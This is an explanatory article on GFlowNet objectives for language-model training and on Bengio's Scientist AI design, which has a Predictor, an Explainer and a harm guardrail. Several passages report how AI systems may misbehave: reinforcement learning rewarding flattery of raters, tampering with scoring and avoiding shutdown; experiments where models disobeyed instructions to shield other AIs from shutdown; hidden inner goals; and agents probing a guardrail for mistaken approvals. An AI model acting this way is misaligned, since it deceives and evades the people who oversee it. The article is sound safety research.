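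*GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the likelihood from the reward. It treats a useful prompt as the hidden text and searches for prompts that make a language model do well on a task. The probability a model gave to the training answers was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on test questions, so the reward instead uses the number of training questions the model answered correctly, along with a language model's prior over prompts. The resulting prompts averaged 78.7% accuracy across six text-classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method.

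### External rewards and larger models

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a GFlowNet loss to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The target distribution is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets its weight. This has the same form as the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

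Their method uses trajectory balance, which needs only complete responses. For a response of L tokens, the loss is

w · [ log N(X) + (1/L) · log ( q / p ) − β · r ]²

where q and p are the probabilities of the response under the trained and original models. N(X) is the total that makes the target probabilities add up to 1, and a small extra network learns to estimate it for each question. Zhu and colleagues divide by L because long responses, of up to 8,000 tokens, made the gradients explode. The weight w corrects for changes in the model since it generated the response. Without this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

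With FlowRL, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on the same benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a popular reward-maximizing algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Zhu and colleagues highlight these gains of 5 and 10 points. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were between 3 and 4 points. PPO and GRPO did better than FlowRL at both sizes on one of the six benchmarks, AMC 2023.

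In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether FlowRL works for the reason its designers gave. When they replaced the learned estimate of log N with random noise, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. The estimate may have little effect because FlowRL rescales the rewards for each question to average zero. The extra network used to learn the estimate also seems to make training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the gradients exploded in 55 of 421 steps. On a small artificial target with three clusters, FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform and missed the clusters. FlowRL's better scores are therefore weak evidence that it matches its intended distribution.

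GFlowRL removes the extra network. At the optimum, βr + log p − log q equals log N for every response to a question, so GFlowRL estimates log N by averaging this quantity over the group of responses already generated during training. It also clips extreme errors. Without this clipping, the 7-billion-parameter model's average falls from 40.9% to 37.0%.

Like FlowRL, it divides by response length, which changes the target. With β = 8, the intended distribution would multiply the original model's odds of a correct response against an incorrect one by e^8, or about 3,000. Liu and colleagues show that if all responses are equally long, dividing by length multiplies β by that length. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the factor becomes e^8000, so the target is effectively the original model's distribution restricted to correct responses, which still preserves variety among them. Differences in length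 distort the target further, though Liu and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

GFlowRL trained stably on much larger models, including two on which FlowRL failed to converge. Its lead over GRPO on the mathematics benchmarks was 8.4 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 30 billion and about 1 at 235 billion, where GFlowRL scored 83.4%. The larger models were also newer and started with much higher scores, so they had less room to improve. On the largest, GFlowRL ran for only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. An AI judge also rated the diversity of GFlowRL's solutions on the 7-billion-parameter model at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO.

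Bartoldson and colleagues' asynchronous trajectory balance (2025) generates responses separately from training, which suits a loss that accepts samples from any source. Another variant, *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), replaces written reasoning with a few continuous vectors inside the model and uses a reward that combines correctness, answer likelihood and brevity. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7% on three tasks, compared with 47.5% for GRPO.

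FlowRL and GFlowRL get their reward from an external check of the answer. Both test whether GFlowNet objectives can train large models, and GFlowRL's results suggest that they can. But the reward no longer depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer, so neither paper shows whether a model can infer hidden explanations from its own probabilities. Sun and colleagues' work is a closer test of that, but its largest model has 7 billion parameters, barely more than the GPT-J model that Hu and colleagues used.

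## The role of amortized inference in Bengio's Scientist AI

Hu and colleagues used posterior sampling to improve a language model's writing and reasoning. Bengio also sees it as a route to safer AI. He argues that common training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody chose, and that a system that only reported Bayesian probabilities would avoid this. Computing those probabilities exactly is intractable, so a network has to learn to approximate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system and called it Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revised the design and gave a mathematical argument for its safety.

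### From hidden goals to a posterior

Chatbots first learn to imitate human text, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can create hidden goals. People deceive each other and protect themselves, so a model that imitates them may do the same. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, which can include flattering the people who rate the answers, tampering with the scoring, or avoiding shutdown.

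In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He thinks imitation of human loyalty easily explains this behaviour, and finds it hard to see as a way to earn reward. He is inferring this from the models' behaviour, which does not establish which stage of training was responsible.

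In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, the Bayesian posterior assigns probabilities to theories about the world. The prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so shorter theories start out more probable. The prior and the data together determine a single correct answer to each question, and the calculation doesn't depend on what people do after hearing that answer. A network that matched the posterior exactly could not adjust its answers to influence anyone, but it could still be wrong, because the data might be misleading or incomplete.

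The one exception is a question that assumes something impossible. The formula for the answer's conditional probability then becomes zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A network with hidden goals could exploit this, so the 2025 proposal calls for screening out contradictory questions.

This posterior is also intractable, so Bengio and colleagues proposed amortized inference, with GFlowNet objectives as one way to train the network. These objectives can use examples generated from the system's own theories, so more computation can improve the approximation without more real-world data.

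The approach works only if training finds the important theories. Bengio and colleagues compared the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where one can never be sure of having found them all. To partly address this, they suggested supplying theories that human scientists had already proposed, much as Hu and colleagues seeded the replay buffer with worked solutions. They also acknowledged that these methods had so far handled only short theories in particular domains.

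### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

The 2026 design starts by relabelling the training data. Most text becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as observed facts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the system learns that the website made the claim and treats whether the Earth is flat as a latent variable. Many repetitions of the claim may then be stronger evidence about the people who make it than about the Earth. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this conversion but do not provide an algorithm.

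The Predictor is a network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. It can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that may bear on the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely the proposed statements are to be true, and how likely the conjecture is in each case. The final answer is an average over these cases:

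Q(y | x) ≈ average of Q(y | x, z) over sampled explanations z

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an amortized proposal model and liken its output to chains of thought, citing Hu and colleagues among others. During training, the Explainer must also include "x is true" among the statements it considers whenever the system has to explain why someone claimed x. The Predictor therefore learns to assign probabilities to facts even in subjects where the data contain only people's opinions.

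Ordinary software, called the scaffold, passes questions to the Predictor and determines which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor about how the release would affect the probability of a specified harm. This check, called the guardrail, uses the same network that produces the answers.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. If the component that generates arguments produces a misleading one, the estimator can give it a low probability. This protects against bad arguments better than against missing ones, since the estimator cannot evaluate an argument it is never given.

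### Why averaging matters

Suppose two theories could explain the evidence about a proposed action. The first has a posterior probability of 0.6 and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%. The second has a posterior probability of 0.4 and puts the risk at 30%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used only the likelier theory. The average risk is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

At about 12%, the same guardrail would block it.

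A generator trained to maximize reward might propose only the first theory, while one that sampled from the posterior would propose the second theory 40% of the time. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only has to propose the second theory, because the Predictor supplies its probability. If the Explainer never proposes it, the average will leave it out, and only the Predictor's direct estimate can reflect the danger.

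The guardrail in the 2026 paper considers only the risk of harm an answer would add, instead of applying a fixed limit like 5%. It compares the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. If abstaining would leave the risk at 0.1%, an answer that raised it to 12% would multiply the odds by about 136, an increase of 4.9 in log-odds. If the risk would be 12% either way, the increase would be zero and the guardrail would release the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this comparison assumes abstaining is the cautious choice, which may not hold in an emergency.

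### What does not carry over from Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues' sampler inherits the probabilities that a pretrained language model assigns, including the mistaken ones that give some invalid arithmetic chains a high reward. The 2026 Predictor is trained from scratch, which is meant to avoid tendencies that a model picks up by imitating people.

The two systems also assign probabilities to different things. Hu and colleagues' sampler assigns them to strings of words, and on the film reviews it spread probability over several ways of calling a review factual. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, which should not depend on how many ways the statement can be phrased.

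The 2026 paper requires only a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise. It does not name a GFlowNet loss, but a footnote cites, for an early implementation, a 2022 paper by Deleu and colleagues that used GFlowNets to infer causal structures. Since any objective with the same unique minimum would meet the requirement, the safety argument does not depend on GFlowNets, and Hu and colleagues' experiments do not test that argument.

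### Reinforcement learning without real-world rewards

GFlowNet training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, which Bengio has criticized. He told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of reinforcement-learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He objects to rewarding a system for what happens in the world, so the contradiction is mostly a matter of terminology.

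The 2026 design rules this out by requiring consequence invariance: training must not reward or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. Hu and colleagues' reward meets this requirement because it is a fixed probability that doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the chain. Training on user approval violates the requirement because the reward depends on how an answer affects the user.

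Rewarding a system for the accuracy of its future predictions would break the rule too. Such a system could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, and in Bengio's extreme example, it might do so by getting people to kill each other. Scientist AI instead learns to explain a fixed set of past data. Developers may add later observations for a new training run, but they may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how accurate each version's predictions were after deployment.

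Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition of consequence invariance, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a move to the right becomes the true probability. A system could steer the point toward position 5 by giving a move to the right a probability above 0.5 whenever the point was below 5, and a probability below 0.5 whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat left and right symmetrically. If it gives a probability of 0.6 for a move to the right from position 3, it must give 0.4 from position −3, but steering toward 5 would require more than 0.5 from both positions.

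The same Predictor could still steer the point toward 0, because that behaviour is symmetrical. The authors acknowledge both this gap and the difficulty of verifying the formal property from a system's behaviour.

### The safety bound

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper counts a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with always abstaining. The main theorem states that, at every step of training,

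probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Both terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group under the random initialization, before training starts. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a group. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is a short sum over the groups, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small.

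Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, a Predictor that consistently overlooked a certain kind of manipulation could make many of these errors together, and the chance of all 10,000 might then be closer to the chance of one.

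For C_bad, they argue that consequence invariance removes any direct signal leading training toward dangerous Predictors, though accidental correlations could still lead it there. Nobody can currently compute either number. Finding many dangerous Predictors at the same loss would show that R_shell is large, but failing to find them would not prove that it is small. Sampling is especially difficult at low losses because a random network almost never predicts well.

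The theorem also measures harm using the posterior's own probabilities. If the data do not reveal a hazard, neither the posterior nor the bound will account for it. A separate assumption is that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Small risks could add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects were additive, the odds would rise about 148-fold.

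Bengio was more confident in the interview, where he called a harmful outcome "astronomically unlikely". The theorem supports this only if both numbers are as small as he expects. The paper also gives a simpler result that does not need C_bad. If the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit, but this does not establish how safe it is at any earlier point.

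### Objections and replies

A real Predictor will always have some approximation error. Bengio and colleagues argue that such errors do not reward the system for steering the world, and that the guardrail can use wide safety margins and abstain when uncertainty is high. These precautions help if the system can detect when it is unreliable. The safety theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so a guardrail that missed the second theory in the earlier example could still allow a dangerous action.

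Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training can produce an inner optimizer, a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal its designers did not specify. The argument for Scientist AI is that a harmful inner optimizer would have to give answers that differ from the posterior on many safety questions, which would raise its loss. The design reserves a minimum share of training for these questions so that such errors affect the loss. However, if a network gave wrong answers only in very rare situations, its average loss would barely change. For those cases, the argument again relies on dangerous Predictors being rare.

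Paul Christiano raised a related concern in 2016, that the posterior itself might favour theories that contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues answered that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This penalty applies to the theories the system considers, but it does not directly penalize a goal hidden in the network's weights. They also argued that computing power is limited, so a network that used some of it for secret planning would predict less accurately.

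A network may also encode knowledge that its outputs don't express. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A model trained to predict what people say may answer as a person would, even if it internally represents something closer to the truth. Scientist AI lets users ask about facts separately from what people say. Its predictions also depend on its explanations, so a misleading explanation should make the predictions less accurate.

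In Hu and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, some of the most common "reasons" explained nothing, which suggests that the pressure for statements to explain the evidence can be weak. Bengio and colleagues expect statements to acquire reliable meanings because the same words must be used to explain evidence from many sources. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because some of the network's beliefs may have no equivalent in natural language.

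Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose voters trust the system so much that forecasting an 80% chance of a candidate winning makes the true chance 80%, while forecasting 30% makes it 30%. Both forecasts would be accurate, and choosing between them would influence the election. The 2026 design asks the Predictor what would happen if the system released each forecast, and each of these questions has one answer. The scaffold then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate if released, using an explicit rule such as the lowest predicted harm. Someone still has to choose the rule, but people can inspect it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

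A harmless Predictor could still become part of a harmful agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then have software carry out the answers. They proposed using the guardrail to block dangerous requests, alongside legal and social controls.

Bengio now plans to build an agent himself, by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. But an agent can search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approved one action in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 unrelated actions would have about a 63% chance of finding a wrongly approved one. Bengio proposes using the same network for the agent and the guardrail, and training the agent to avoid actions where the guardrail is uncertain. He told Wiblin that similar mathematical guarantees would apply. However,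 *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, notes that the published safety case does not cover agents built on the Predictor.

Wiblin also questioned whether the approach could compete. He argued that a system that cannot act may learn less than one that can run experiments, and that AI companies would presumably be investing in Scientist AI if it were likely to be more capable. Bengio replied that the Predictor can estimate which experiments would be most informative, and that learning causes should help it handle unfamiliar situations. He said companies are too focused on short-term competition to try a different method, and noted that he had not yet published the mathematics. He did not cite any direct comparison with a conventional model.

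Bengio agreed that training a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing cost. He also suggested that a guardrail could use less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 proposal, which requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it monitors.

Bengio currently plans to build the guardrail first and the agent later. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, while training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero therefore plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with conventional models of the same size. It will also fine-tune larger existing models, which is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees. It aims to show that honesty improves without a loss of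 capability. Measuring capability has already proved difficult because even a little fine-tuning on any data lowered most open-weight models' benchmark scores. Bengio attributes this drop to the original models having overfitted the benchmarks.
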